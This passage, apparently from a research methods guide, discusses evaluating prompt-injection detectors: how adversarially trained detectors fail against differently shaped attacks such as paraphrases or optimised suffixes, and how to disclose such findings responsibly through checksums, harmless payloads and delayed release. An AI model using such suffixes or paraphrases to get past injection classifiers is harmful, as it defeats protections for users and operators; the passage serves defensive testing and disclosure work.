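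Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained an image detector against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. On one dataset, this training cut the share of attacks that passed from 99.8% to 53.8%. Two other attacks with the same limit, not used in training, passed about as often as the original. But an attack that limited the total change across the image passed about 95% of the time on two of the three datasets. This suggests that testing with a new algorithm is not enough if it makes the same kind of change as the attacks used in training. A text detector trained against paraphrases should also be tested against optimised suffixes, and one trained against suffixes should be tested against paraphrases.

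### Letting others check the results

Such a study will produce attacks that could work on live applications. Other people need to be able to check the findings, but not all of them need the attacks. The researchers can publish the detector's version and threshold, the harmless texts used to set that threshold, the original payloads, the outcome for each payload, the budgets and the scoring code. They can withhold the finished attacks and publish only a checksum of the file that contains them, like the checksums for PIDS-Bench.

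A checksum can also show that researchers planned an analysis in advance, if they publish the checksum before the tests. Russinovich released checksums of his test plans alongside the results, but acknowledges that no outside party recorded when he made them.

An independent tester can verify the main claim without learning the attack method. The tester chooses 20 new, harmless payloads, such as instructions to print a fixed phrase. The researchers send back an attack text for each payload, and the tester runs these texts on their own copies of the detector and the protected model. If the true success rate is 38%, as in the invented example, at least four of the 20 will work about 98% of the time. If the true rate is only 5%, that will happen less than 2% of the time.

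Harmless payloads reduce but don't remove the risk of publishing examples. If one suffix works with many payloads, anyone can attach it to a harmful one, so researchers should be especially reluctant to release it. They should also give the detector's developer time to respond before publishing. This helps only partly for an open classifier, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

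Publishing attacks can sometimes help defenders more than attackers. Chen and colleagues released the optimised injections from their training, many of which would be expensive for others to generate. Other developers can train on them, and in the researchers' own tests this made attacks 2.5 to 22.5 times less likely to succeed. The release seems reasonable because the benefit to defenders has been measured and the payloads are mild. The published example only asks the model for an anagram of "fire". The case for publishing is much weaker for a suffix that gets past a widely used classifier, because attackers could use it immediately, while each operator would first have to retrain or replace the detector.
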